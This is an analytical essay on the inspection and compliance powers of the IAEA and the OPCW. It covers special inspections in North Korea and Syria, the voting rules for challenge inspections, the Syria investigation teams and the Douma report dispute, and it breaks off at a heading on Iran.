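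The Director General can request a special inspection, but only the Board can demand one as "essential and urgent", and only after he has reported to it. Since he is under the Board's authority, the governors could presumably order him to report, but they would still depend on his inspectors for the evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a government demand a challenge inspection of a neighbour it suspects, but a government has no such right at the IAEA. It can only give its information to the Director General and hope that he acts.

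### What the Board settled after Iraq

The agency hardly used this power before 1991. After the Gulf War, inspectors working in Iraq under a Security Council mandate discovered a large secret weapons programme that ordinary safeguards had missed. Iraq had exploited the limits on inspectors' access, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written for the US Department of Energy. At the Tuwaitha research centre, the agency had been inspecting three declared facilities while Iraqi scientists did secret work in other buildings on the site, which no inspector had entered.

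Before the war, at least one government had suspected Tarmiya, where Iraq had built a uranium enrichment plant. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have followed up even if that government had told it in time, because a special inspection would have required much stronger evidence. The agency and its members had set that standard themselves, although Article 73 does not require it.

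In November 1991 the Secretariat sent the Board a paper, GOV/2554, which held that the existing agreements already gave the agency the right to conduct special inspections, including at undeclared sites. Director General Hans Blix therefore did not ask for new powers. He asked the Board to take note that he intended to use the existing ones, to request that governments voluntarily give him information, and to accept a small unit under his direction to assess it. GOV/2554 listed the kinds of information that could lead to a special inspection, such as scientific journals, data on exports of sensitive equipment, and information governments had collected "through national means", a diplomatic term for intelligence.

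The agency's right to carry out special inspections met little opposition, partly because the Secretariat had consulted governments beforehand. On 25 February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the agency could carry them out "when necessary and appropriate" and could obtain access to additional information and locations. It also anticipated that special inspections "should only occur on rare occasions".

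That phrase can be read in two ways, and Rosenthal and colleagues could not establish which one the governors meant. The governors may have been predicting that few states would cheat, so the agency would seldom need the power. Or they may have been telling Blix to try everything else first, even when he had grounds for suspicion. A prediction would not bind a Director General, but because he works under the Board's control, he has good reason to treat an ambiguous phrase as a warning.

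Intelligence was more controversial, and the Board's decision left it out. Germany and Belgium, whose proposed wording the Board had not adopted, said afterwards that they regretted this. The German governor said that it was for the Director General to decide whether and when to arrange a special inspection, and that he was responsible for using all the information he had, whatever its source, once he and his staff had assessed it critically. France thought the agreed text already let him use such information. The chairman regarded the question as closed because members had agreed on the wording in informal talks.

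The Board had neither authorised nor forbidden the use of intelligence. This made the text acceptable to everyone, but Blix would not know whether the governors would back him until a real case arose.

### North Korea, 1992 to 1994

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not enter into force until 10 April 1992. It declared its nuclear material on 4 May, and inspectors began to check the declaration that month. North Korea said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990, at a plant at Yongbyon that it called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

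The inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces inside the plant for microscopic traces. The agency had only recently gained access to the wiping technique through its work in Iraq, and North Korea allowed it voluntarily. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview transcript from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a former IAEA official identified as Demetrius recalled that the North Koreans did not know what the agency could learn from it.

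By July 1992 the agency's sample results contradicted North Korea's declaration. The plutonium's composition did not fit the history of the fuel it had supposedly come from. The plutonium also did not match the waste, although North Korea said both came from the same reprocessing campaign. The samples indicated several campaigns, so North Korea might have had undeclared plutonium, and the agency could not tell whether the amount was grams or kilograms.

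Radioactive waste could help answer the question, because its composition reflects the fuel it came from. The United States gave the agency satellite images of two structures near the plant that looked like disguised waste stores. In September 1992 North Korea had allowed agency officials a brief visit to one of these sites, where they saw what seemed to be a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that it also had a floor below ground.

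Months of consultation followed, in Vienna and in North Korea, as Article 77 requires. North Korea refused further visits, saying that the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear work. It also objected that the agency had used information from a third party. Blix replied that military sites were not exempt if the agency had reason to think access to them was relevant to safeguards. On the third-party information, his officials pointed out that their doubts had started with their own samples.

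On 9 February 1993 Blix formally invoked Article 73. He asked for records that could explain the inconsistencies and for access to both sites, with the right to take samples. The North Korean atomic energy minister came to Vienna for talks on 20 and 21 February, but they made no meaningful progress. Blix reported to the Board the next day.

The governors then saw the satellite images, which by Demetrius's account showed a waste area that North Korea had later covered with earth and planted with trees. He recalled that the Board had never before seen such a presentation about a single state. Rosenthal and colleagues write that the governors were "stunned to silence". On 25 February, exactly a year after its decision had left out intelligence, the Board declared that access to the sites and the information was essential and urgent. It told Blix to keep talking and to report back within a month.

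On 10 March North Korea put off its decision on receiving inspectors, citing a military exercise by the United States and South Korea and its own "state of semi war". Blix answered the same day that neither could suspend the safeguards agreement. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Blix replied at once that withdrawal takes three months and that the agreement remained in force until then. The Board confirmed his reading on 18 March. The next day Blix warned North Korea that without access he would have to report non-compliance when the Board met at the end of the month.

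On 31 March Blix reported that North Korea was violating Articles 18, 73 and 77 by withholding access to the sites and the information, and Article 71 by also refusing ordinary inspections. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance, "based on the Report of the Director General", and found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. It referred both findings to the Security Council, 51 days after Blix's original request.

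Blix acted first at every stage, and the Board then supported him. North Korea's minister complained in June that the Secretariat had "made the Board" adopt the resolution on special inspection, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993). He was right that the Secretariat had taken the initiative, but the Board had the evidence before it, could have declined to act, and explicitly endorsed the Secretariat's efforts on 18 March.

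On 11 May 1993, the Security Council called on North Korea to comply. A month later, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty but still refused the special inspection. When an agency team went to Pyongyang in September, North Korean officials demanded that the agency apologise, rescind its resolutions and call the responsible staff to account.

Inspectors returned in March 1994 to carry out an agreed list of checks at the declared facilities, but North Korea blocked some of the checks at the reprocessing plant. In May it began to unload fuel from its reactor without the measures the agency had requested. The inspectors needed to select and secure certain fuel rods for later measurement, to determine whether this was the reactor's first load, as North Korea had declared. In early June Blix reported that this was no longer possible. On 10 June the Board suspended all non-medical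 assistance to North Korea. North Korea left the IAEA three days later, but its safeguards agreement stayed in force.

By mid-September 1994, nineteen months after Blix's request, inspectors had still not gained access to either site, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994). They had seen only the upper part of one building, five months before he invoked Article 73. North Korea had begun to make the scope of ordinary inspections depend on its talks with the United States, a link the agency rejected but could not prevent. Those talks led to the Agreed Framework of October 1994, under which North Korea froze its Yongbyon facilities, with the IAEA supervising the freeze.

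Rosenthal and colleagues count the case as a success for the agency because it detected, investigated and reported the violation, even though the Security Council could not compel North Korea to comply. That is a fair judgment of the inspectors and Blix, but the special inspection failed as a way of getting into a building.

### Syria, 2007 to 2026

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2012), Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, told the Board on 2 June 2008 that the agency had received information that the building was an unfinished nuclear reactor containing no nuclear material. Inspectors visited the site that month and found particles of chemically processed uranium, which Syria said came from the weapons used in the attack. According to World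 Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*, Syria refused from then on to discuss the matter in substance and provided no documents to support its claim that the building was not nuclear.

Syria's information was plainly "not adequate" in the sense of Article 73, but neither ElBaradei nor Yukiya Amano, who succeeded him in December 2009, requested a special inspection. Instead, Amano reported on 24 May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. According to Nuclear Engineering International, he said that Syria had had ample time to cooperate and that the agency had enough information without its help. Mark Hibbs, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wrote in *Amano's Influence and the IAEA Fall Meetings* (2011) that the United States and other Western governments had openly encouraged reporting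 a conclusion without an inspection.

On 9 June the Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. Seventeen governors voted in favour and six against, including Russia and China. Eleven abstained and one was absent, diplomats told Naharnet, a Lebanese news site. The Board based its finding on Syria's failure to declare the construction and submit the design, so it did not need Syria to have refused a special inspection.

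A request for a special inspection in Syria in 2008 would have put a simpler question to the Board. Governors who doubted that anyone could prove what a destroyed building had been could still have seen whether Syria admitted inspectors. The Board might also have reached a finding sooner. Its finding against Syria came three years after the inspectors' only visit, while its finding against North Korea came seven weeks after Blix's request. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* noted that several governments also questioned the grounds for the 2011 referral.

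Article 18 would have fitted Syria badly, because it requires the Board to decide that an action is essential and urgent to verify that nuclear material is not being diverted. In North Korea the inspectors had plutonium samples that contradicted the country's declaration, whereas in Syria they had a bombed building that, by the account they had received, had never contained fuel. ElBaradei could have argued, correctly, that a nearly finished reactor needs fuel from somewhere, but he did not know where that fuel was.

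In 2024 the agency began to obtain access to three sites connected with Dair Alzour, according to an EU statement to the Board (EU, 2025). Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad that December, and *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites* (Kroepke, 2025) reported that the new government promised unrestricted access in June 2025. On 17 July 2026 the government wrote to the agency about a hidden store, which nobody outside Syria seems to have known about until recently. Inspectors who went there in August had to tear down walls and crawl through narrow passages, Grossi told journalists (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, of which 55 tonnes was in 8,808 fuel rods, according to a Turkish news report, *UAEA Yönetim Kurulu, Esed rejimi döneminden kalan Suriye'nin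 nükleer dosyasını kapattı*. The rest was scrap and waste.

On 1 September Grossi reported that the agency had resolved its outstanding questions. It had confirmed the reactor, the plant that made its fuel and the place where Syria had kept the fuel. On 9 September the Board resolved by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). The resolution also ended the provisions of the 2011 finding, took Syria off the Board's agenda and asked Grossi to report on the excavations still under way. Sonia Farrey, who delivered the British statement, said that the Board had been right to keep the item open until then and asked for further reports on where the uranium had come from (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*).

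The unresolved case gave the new government something to settle, but inspectors gained access because the old government fell. A special inspection in 2008 would almost certainly have missed the fuel, because the agency could have requested access only to places it already knew about.

### Why directors-general rarely ask

One explanation is that a Director General expects the state to refuse. North Korea gave later directors-general a concrete reason to fear refusal. After Blix requested a special inspection there, the agency also lost much of its ordinary access, and by December 1993 he had to tell the Board that safeguards no longer gave meaningful assurance even about declared material. A Director General considering a special inspection in a country with many declared facilities has to weigh the access the agency could lose. The argument is much weaker for Syria, where ElBaradei and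 Amano had less ordinary access to protect because the only declared reactor was a small research one.

A refusal may also help a Director General who wants a decision more than access to the building. A refusal is easier for governors to understand than an argument about isotopes, and it starts the process that leads to the Security Council.

The Director General also has to consider whether the Board will support him. Blix had the satellite images, and the governors adopted three resolutions supporting him within five weeks. Amano had only 17 of 35 governors behind him in 2011. Because abstentions do not count, those 17 could still have passed an "essential and urgent" demand over the six who opposed him. A narrow win is a greater risk than a loss, because the state could dismiss the demand as the work of one bloc. A Director General who wants another term has a further reason to avoid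 splitting the Board.

However, a Director General has some influence over the Board's mood, and one who cites its reluctance may have helped create it. Hibbs notes that in 2003 ElBaradei actively discouraged the governors from finding Iran non-compliant, whereas in 2011 Amano gave them the grounds for acting against Syria.

The high threshold that the agency and its members set for themselves explains the most cases. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, special inspections came to look confrontational and worth attempting only if the Director General could present a compelling case. Demetrius, an agency insider, likewise said everyone assumed that a state facing a special inspection was under suspicion. This reluctance predated North Korea's refusal. The only earlier special inspection was in Romania, whose government requested it to clear up what its predecessor had done.

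Such a high threshold for special inspections also sustains itself. If the agency had used them to clear up minor gaps in records, a request would carry little stigma, and a state could agree without seeming to confess. Because the agency almost never uses them, each request amounts to an accusation. The Board's remark about "rare occasions" made this worse, whatever the governors meant by it. Governments resist accusations more than routine checks, and governors hesitate longer to support them, which adds to both the fear of refusal and the doubts about the Board.

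### Complementary access

The member states eventually created another means of access for inspectors. The Secretariat drafted a model Additional Protocol in 1996, a committee open to all members negotiated it, and the Board approved it in May 1997. Under what the agency calls complementary access, inspectors can go to any building on the site of a declared facility, which would have opened the rest of Tuwaitha to them. They can also visit closed-down facilities and certain factories, and seek access elsewhere in the country when they have a question about the state's declaration or find an inconsistency in it. The model protocol normally requires 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if inspectors are already at the site.

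Access under an Additional Protocol does not require a Board vote. The Director General also does not have to declare the state's information inadequate, so agency staff can request access as part of their ordinary work, and nobody has to treat the request as an accusation. The legal difference from a special inspection is when the state consents. Under Article 77, the agency needs the state's agreement to each additional place, and only the Board can press a state that withholds it. A state with an Additional Protocol has agreed in advance, so it can violate its obligations by refusing access, even if the Board has never discussed the place. The Board approves the protocol once, and after that the Director General decides on the visits.

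The duty to give access is weaker at places with no declared connection to nuclear work. If a state cannot give access, the protocol lets it try to satisfy the agency by other means, such as access to a neighbouring location. A government that wants to stall can argue about whether it is able to give access.

When a state refuses access, the matter still goes to the Board. In 2020 Iran refused requests for complementary access to two sites under the protocol, which it was then applying without having ratified it. Grossi had made the requests on his own authority, but after Iran refused he had to go to the Board, as Blix had done. Inspectors had visited both sites by the end of September, little more than three months after the Board's resolution, which was a better result than Blix got at Yongbyon.

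Inspectors can use complementary access only in states that have accepted the protocol, and Syria had not done so when the Board closed its file on the country. The EU (2026) urged Syria to conclude a protocol without delay, and Britain made a similar appeal. Until Syria does, it remains under ordinary safeguards. If inspectors came to suspect a second hidden store and Syria refused to show it to them, Grossi's strongest legal tool would still be Article 73.

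## Inspections under the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member state at short notice, and the inspectors go unless the Executive Council stops them within 12 hours. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, would also let a government request an inspection, but the inspectors would go only if that treaty's Executive Council voted to send them.

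### The 12-hour rule

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the government sends its inspection request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time, with the information behind its suspicion. The Director-General immediately checks that the request is complete, helps the government complete it if necessary, and begins to prepare a team. He must pass the request to the accused state at least 12 hours before the team is due to arrive.

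This check concerns the form of the request. Nothing in the article allows the Director-General to reject a complete request because he thinks it unwise. He chooses the inspectors and issues their mandate, but the mandate must conform to the request.

The Council can discuss the case, but its discussions must not delay the inspection. It can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request, on the ground that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. The Council has 41 members, so 31 must object. Any 11 members can therefore prevent the Council from stopping an inspection by abstaining or staying away, and they do not have to defend the inspection in public.

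Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, so if both sit on the Council, only 39 members can. The threshold presumably stays at 31, since the article counts "all its members", and in that case nine members are enough to keep the Council from stopping the inspection.

Article IV of the test ban treaty sets the opposite default, under which an inspection would go ahead only if at least 30 of the Council's 51 members voted for it. This means 22 members could stop an inspection by withholding their votes.

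| | Challenge inspection (chemical weapons) | On-site inspection (test ban) |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| If the Council does nothing | The inspectors go | The inspectors stay |
| Votes that change this | 31 against | 30 in favour |
| Smallest group that can prevent the change | 11 that do not vote against | 22 that do not vote in favour |

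If 25 members of the test ban Council vote for an inspection, 10 vote against and 16 abstain, the inspection fails. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a challenge inspection would go ahead even if 25 Council members opposed it and only five supported it. Governments that want to stay out of a quarrel between two others tend to abstain, which helps the accuser under the chemical weapons treaty and the accused under the test ban treaty.

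The test ban treaty makes it much harder to start an inspection than to continue one. The Council must approve an inspection before it begins. The inspectors report on their progress within 25 days of that approval, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all the Council's members votes to end it.

The 12-hour rule moves power from the Council to any government that suspects a violation. The Director-General gains less, because although a majority opposed to an inspection cannot stop his team unless it reaches 31 votes, he can neither start a challenge inspection nor refuse one. The IAEA's Director General, by contrast, can request a special inspection on his own judgment.

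The Council regains control after the inspection. It reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether anyone has broken the Convention and whether the state that requested the inspection abused its right to do so. If there was abuse, the Council examines whether the requesting state should pay some of the costs.

### Why no government has asked

No member state had requested a challenge inspection since the Convention entered into force in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), which the Director-General sent to the Council that July. No later request has come to light. Britain's speech to the Conference in November 2026, published as the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, discussed suspected violations in Ukraine, Syria and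 Sudan but mentioned no such request. So the Council has never had to hold the 12-hour vote, and the lack of challenge inspections must be due to the governments that could have requested them.

One explanation for the lack of requests is "mutual confidence and trust" between member states, according to *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, an article published by the Indian defence institute IDSA about 16 years into the Convention's life. The early record does not support this. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) notes that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the Convention, and that Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. Neither accuser asked for inspectors.

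Tucker's explanation combined politics, the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear of a retaliatory request. The last two follow from the procedure. A government has to provide the information behind its suspicion, and the accused state may be able to work out its source. The accused state can also respond with its own request, which the Council will find equally hard to stop. If the United States had sent inspectors to an Iranian factory, Iran could have had them sent to an American one.

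An inspection may also find nothing. It can last at most 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to more. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find evidence as obvious as filled munitions, although they might find a pattern of discrepancies that suggested a violation. A clean report would embarrass the accuser and help the accused, even if the accused had moved the evidence in time.

Syria in April 2018 is the hardest case to explain. On 7 April, a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites that they linked to chemical weapons. Greengarden, a law student, argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the Americans could have met every requirement for requesting an inspection. He quotes Paul Walker, a disarmament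 specialist, who asked why they did not send inspectors if they knew enough to choose targets.

The record of the Barzah research centre, one of the three targets of the April 2018 strikes on Syria, may explain why no state requested a challenge inspection there. The OPCW's Executive Council had ordered inspections of the centre in 2016, and the most recent, in November 2017, had found nothing inconsistent with the Convention. Greengarden suspects that Syria had time to clear the site, because it postponed the first visit and inspectors entered more than five weeks after giving notice. A challenge inspection would have allowed far less time, but it would have covered only the site named in the request. If inspectors had found nothing at Barzah a third time, Syria would have cited the result for years. By May 2026 the OPCW had information on more than 100 undeclared places in Syria that might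 have been involved in chemical weapons work, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

Another opportunity for a challenge inspection came in 2020, after somebody poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The website al-bab (2020), which covers Middle Eastern politics, mentioned such an inspection in Russia as one possible outcome, but nobody requested it.

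In 2002 Tucker reported a worry that challenge inspections would lose their credibility unless someone requested one soon. A first request after almost 30 years would now be a very serious accusation, much as special inspections became accusations at the IAEA. The Director-General's 2025 note described challenge inspections, and the Convention's procedure for investigating alleged use, as products of "a different security and political environment". It listed instead improvised missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. These missions did not require an accusation, and in Syria the Director-General took the initiative.

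### The Fact-Finding Mission

Besides challenge inspections, the Convention provides for investigations at the request of a state that says it has been attacked with chemical weapons. The Director-General starts these without a Council vote. This was little use in Syria, where the government was the main suspect and would have had to request an investigation of itself. Greengarden thinks the OPCW's staff used the Fact-Finding Mission in Douma to get around this obstacle.

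Ahmet Üzümcü, then Director-General, had set up the mission in 2014 on his own initiative and without a vote. According to the International Peace Institute, a think tank, he relied on his authority to uphold the Convention's "object and purpose", and Council decisions and a 2013 Security Council resolution on Syria had reinforced that authority. The institute calls this an "inherent" power, meaning one that comes with the office although no article spells it out.

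The claim that the Director-General may look into a suspicion on his own initiative is open to challenge. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention has him convene experts for this purpose when the Council calls on him, so a strict reader could conclude that the drafters meant the Council to decide. But the secretariat can hardly fulfil its duty to report doubts about compliance if it may not look into them.

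The question was less pressing because Syria had agreed to the mission's terms in an exchange of letters, and because the mission was to establish only whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them.

The Executive Council formally endorsed the mission in February 2015, when it noted that the Director-General intended to include the mission's reports in his monthly reports on Syria. That decision and another in November required the mission to study all the available information on alleged attacks. The Security Council recalled the February decision in its Resolution 2209. By the time the governments on the Executive Council took a position, the mission had been working for months, and to stop it they would have had to disown findings about chlorine attacks. Üzümcü had effectively shifted the burden to those who wanted to stop the mission, much as the 12-hour rule does, but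 the treaty set no deadline or voting threshold for stopping it. His inherent power would still not have got a team into Syria without its consent.

### The Investigation and Identification Team

In August 2015 the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a body of the UN and the OPCW, to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. It blamed the Syrian armed forces for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. Its mandate expired in November 2017, after Russia vetoed its renewal, with several important cases still uninvestigated.

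Supporters of further investigation then took the matter to the OPCW, where no government has a veto. Sixty-five member states, a third of the membership, asked for a special session of the Conference. On 27 June 2018 the Conference adopted a British proposal by 82 votes to 24, according to al-bab's *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018). The proposal needed two thirds of the votes cast, or 71 of the 106, and abstentions did not count, as in the vote that removed Bustani. The 82 governments in favour were fewer than half of the members.

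The decision required the secretariat to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. It covered cases where the Fact-Finding Mission had found that use was at least likely and the joint mechanism had not issued a report. Fernando Arias, who became Director-General a month after the vote, created the Investigation and Identification Team to carry out the decision, and the team began work in June 2019.

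In its first findings, published in April 2020, the team concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on Ltamenah, a village in Hama province, in March 2017. In one, a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of the hospital, affecting at least 30 people. In another, a military jet dropped a bomb containing sarin, a nerve agent, affecting at least 60, according to passages that al-bab (2020) quoted.

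The team's reports go to the Council and the UN Secretary-General "for their consideration", and governments decide what follows. In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks and its remaining chemical weapons, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights and some other privileges, the first time the organisation had done this to a member.

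The Conference also decided that Syria would get its rights back once the Director-General had reported that it had completed all the measures. This gave Arias the unusual power to settle, through his report, when a state could vote again. But in November 2025, with a new government in Damascus, the Conference changed the rule and let the Council decide, "taking into account any progress made". Arias reported the following May that Syria had still not completed any of the measures. In July the Council restored its voting rights anyway, citing its "constructive engagement" with the OPCW, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Arias welcomed the decision. He had reported a good deal of progress by then, including dozens of hidden munitions that his staff had found with Syrian help, so the governments had reasons for their choice,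 though it meant dropping a condition they had set themselves while Assad was in power.

### Did the secretariat exceed its powers?

Syria opposed the 2018 decision, and Russia still regards it as unlawful. In October 2025 its representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, told the Council that "any activity" to identify those responsible for violations goes beyond the Convention's mandate, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025). If he is right, the Conference could not give the secretariat this task by majority vote.

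The usual reply rests on Article VIII, which makes the Conference responsible for overseeing the Convention and reviewing compliance with it. In the team's fifth report, the OPCW (2026) also explains that the team establishes who did what and leaves the Council and the Conference to decide whether a state broke the law. The team is not a court and cannot make final findings of non-compliance.

In practice this distinction is small, because the Convention bans the use of chemical weapons in all circumstances. Once investigators establish that a Syrian air force jet dropped sarin, governments have little left to decide legally. Tarabrin's "any activity" is too broad, because Article IX has inspectors gather facts on whether a particular state has broken the Convention before the Council judges that state. The secretariat may therefore already collect evidence against a named government.

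A narrower and stronger objection would be that the 2018 decision lacks two safeguards of a challenge inspection. In a challenge inspection, another government has to make the accusation and take responsibility for it, and the Council has 12 hours to object. Under the 2018 decision, the Conference voted once, and the team then selected its own cases from those that met the conditions.

Russia also objects to the evidence. When the first report came out, Russia's mission in The Hague complained that the team had relied on work by the Fact-Finding Mission that broke the rules on collecting and keeping material evidence, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Moscow, Damascus Reject OPCW Accusations on Chemical Weapons Attacks*. Investigators who get their samples from others do have a weaker case than those who take their own. But Syria helped create this weakness by refusing to cooperate, which kept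 the team from investigating there until Assad fell.

### The Douma report

The most damaging dispute began inside the secretariat. In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported that a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine had been used in Douma. It did not assign blame, which was outside its mandate. Leaked documents then showed that some people who had worked on the case disagreed with the published report.

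Brendan Whelan, a former OPCW inspector who had worked on the investigation, objected that the final report's timeline omitted a trip he and colleagues had made to Germany in June 2018. The toxicologists they consulted there had ruled out chlorine as the cause of death. TRANSCEND Media Service's *Highly Protected*, a polemical article that takes Whelan's side, describes an August 2019 email in which he asked two officials who had gone with him to help him raise the matter. He wanted at least "a satisfactory explanation".

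Arias stood by the report. In February 2020 he published the results of an inquiry into the leaks, which found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. He told the member states that the two had incomplete information about the investigation and that the evidence did not support their views. This account of the two men may be fair, but it does not explain why the report left out the toxicologists.

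The Investigation and Identification Team examined the case separately. In January 2023, after almost two years, it concluded that at least one Syrian military helicopter had dropped gas cylinders on residential buildings, killing 43 named people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. It had consulted another toxicologist, whom it did not name, and found the victims' symptoms "overall" consistent with chlorine. Syria's foreign ministry replied that the report lacked any evidence, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Denies OPCW’s Findings on Chemical Weapon Attack in 2018*. In 2025 Russia was still alleging "direct forgery" in the Security Council, where other members defended the secretariat, according to the United Nations' *International Support Key to Fully Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

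The 2023 investigation makes it considerably more likely that the 2019 conclusion was correct, but it does not settle Whelan's complaint, which is about what the member states were entitled to read. The Convention's general rules on inspections allow inspectors to attach differing observations to a report. If the secretariat had attached a page on the German consultation, explaining why it gave the consultation little weight, governments could have judged the disagreement. Instead they learned of it from leaks, which gave Russia an argument it could use against every later report. The Council depends on the Director-General for its facts, so it also depends on him to tell it when his experts disagree.

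### The teams in 2026

The Office of Special Missions, which the secretariat created in 2025, now handles both lines of work on Syria. The OPCW (2025) reported in July 2025 that the Fact-Finding Mission had deployed three times since the Council's previous session and was examining more than 16 incidents. Unrest in the region forced staff to leave Syria in March 2026, and the mission rescheduled its postponed interviews and site visits for June.

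The Investigation and Identification Team issued its fifth report in January 2026, on an attack in Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder near a hospital in a cave system, injuring 35 named people. The team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. For the first time, a Syrian government cooperated with the team, giving it full access to the country and documents.

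Arias refused to extend the team's work beyond Syria. The 2018 decision also mentions "universal attribution", which some governments wanted him to read as permission to name perpetrators elsewhere. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), he answered that the phrase stated a principle and gave the secretariat no task. He said that the Conference would never have granted such a power in 2018, and that the member states would have to decide on each new country. His staff took the same position in Ukraine, where they confirmed that soldiers had found riot-control grenades along the front. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* reported that they told the Council their mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from".

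In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation, which blamed Russia. The secretariat confirmed that its methods met the OPCW's standards, and Britain asked the members to support the "necessary next step", in which the OPCW itself would identify those responsible. Supporters would need two thirds of the votes cast in the Conference, as in 2018, and an organisation able to do the work. Sabrina Dallafior, who succeeded Arias in the summer, told her staff in November that missing contributions, above all from the largest contributor, would force a pause in operations in December, including deployments to Syria, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026).

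## Deciding that a state has broken its safeguards obligations

Governments broadly accept that IAEA inspectors look for violations and that the Board makes the formal finding, whereas Russia denies that the OPCW's staff may name the perpetrators of a chemical attack. Governments disagree, however, about how plainly the IAEA's Director General should describe a violation before the Board has voted. His wording matters because a finding of non-compliance obliges the Board to report the state to the UN Security Council. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran the day after the Board made such a finding.

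### Article XII.C, step by step

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors are responsible for "determining whether there is compliance" with a state's undertakings. They must report any violation to the Director General, who must then pass their report to the Board of Governors. The Board must call on the state to immediately remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and report the non-compliance to all the agency's members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

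If the state does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board may penalize it by cutting off the agency's assistance and asking for the return of material and equipment. If a state persistently violates its agreement, the General Conference may suspend its membership rights by a two-thirds vote, on the Board's recommendation.

In practice the Director General has some discretion, although this procedure, read literally, gives him none. He reports in his own name, chooses the wording, and uses assessments by staff who answer to him.

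The drafters in 1956 had in mind states that received nuclear material or equipment through the agency, and the article still refers to "recipient" states. The agency now applies it to countries whose entire civilian nuclear programme is under safeguards, where inspectors routinely find small discrepancies in the nuclear material accounts. If each one counted as non-compliance, the Board would have to report dozens of governments to the United Nations. Somebody in the Secretariat therefore has to decide which lapses are serious, and the Statute provides no test for this.

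The statute requires the Director General to act "thereupon" and the offending state to act "forthwith", but it sets no deadline for the Board's report to the Security Council.

### When the agency cannot tell

Article 19 of the model safeguards agreement allows the Board to act without finding that the state has broken any rule. The Board need only find that the agency is "not able to verify" that the state has kept all its nuclear material out of weapons. If a government shuts inspectors out for long enough, the Board can make this finding without evidence that any material is missing.

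To protect the state, the Board must consider how much assurance safeguards have already provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. The Board may then report the state to the Security Council, but it does not have to.

The Statute also has a general clause, Article III.B.4, under which the agency notifies the Security Council of questions within the Council's competence.

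| Legal basis | What the Board has to conclude | Report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|
| Article XII.C of the Statute | The state has not complied | Required |
| Article 19 of the safeguards agreement | The agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons | Allowed |
| Article III.B.4 of the Statute | The agency's work has raised questions within the Council's competence | Required |

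The Board relied on both Article XII.C and Article 19 against North Korea in 1993, and on all three provisions against Iran in 2025. A finding under Article 19 depends especially on the Director General, because he is the person who knows what his inspectors can verify. Once he has told the governors that the inspectors cannot verify something, the governors can disagree only by claiming to know better than he does what inspectors can verify, or by deciding that the state deserves more time.

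### Iran, 2003 to 2006

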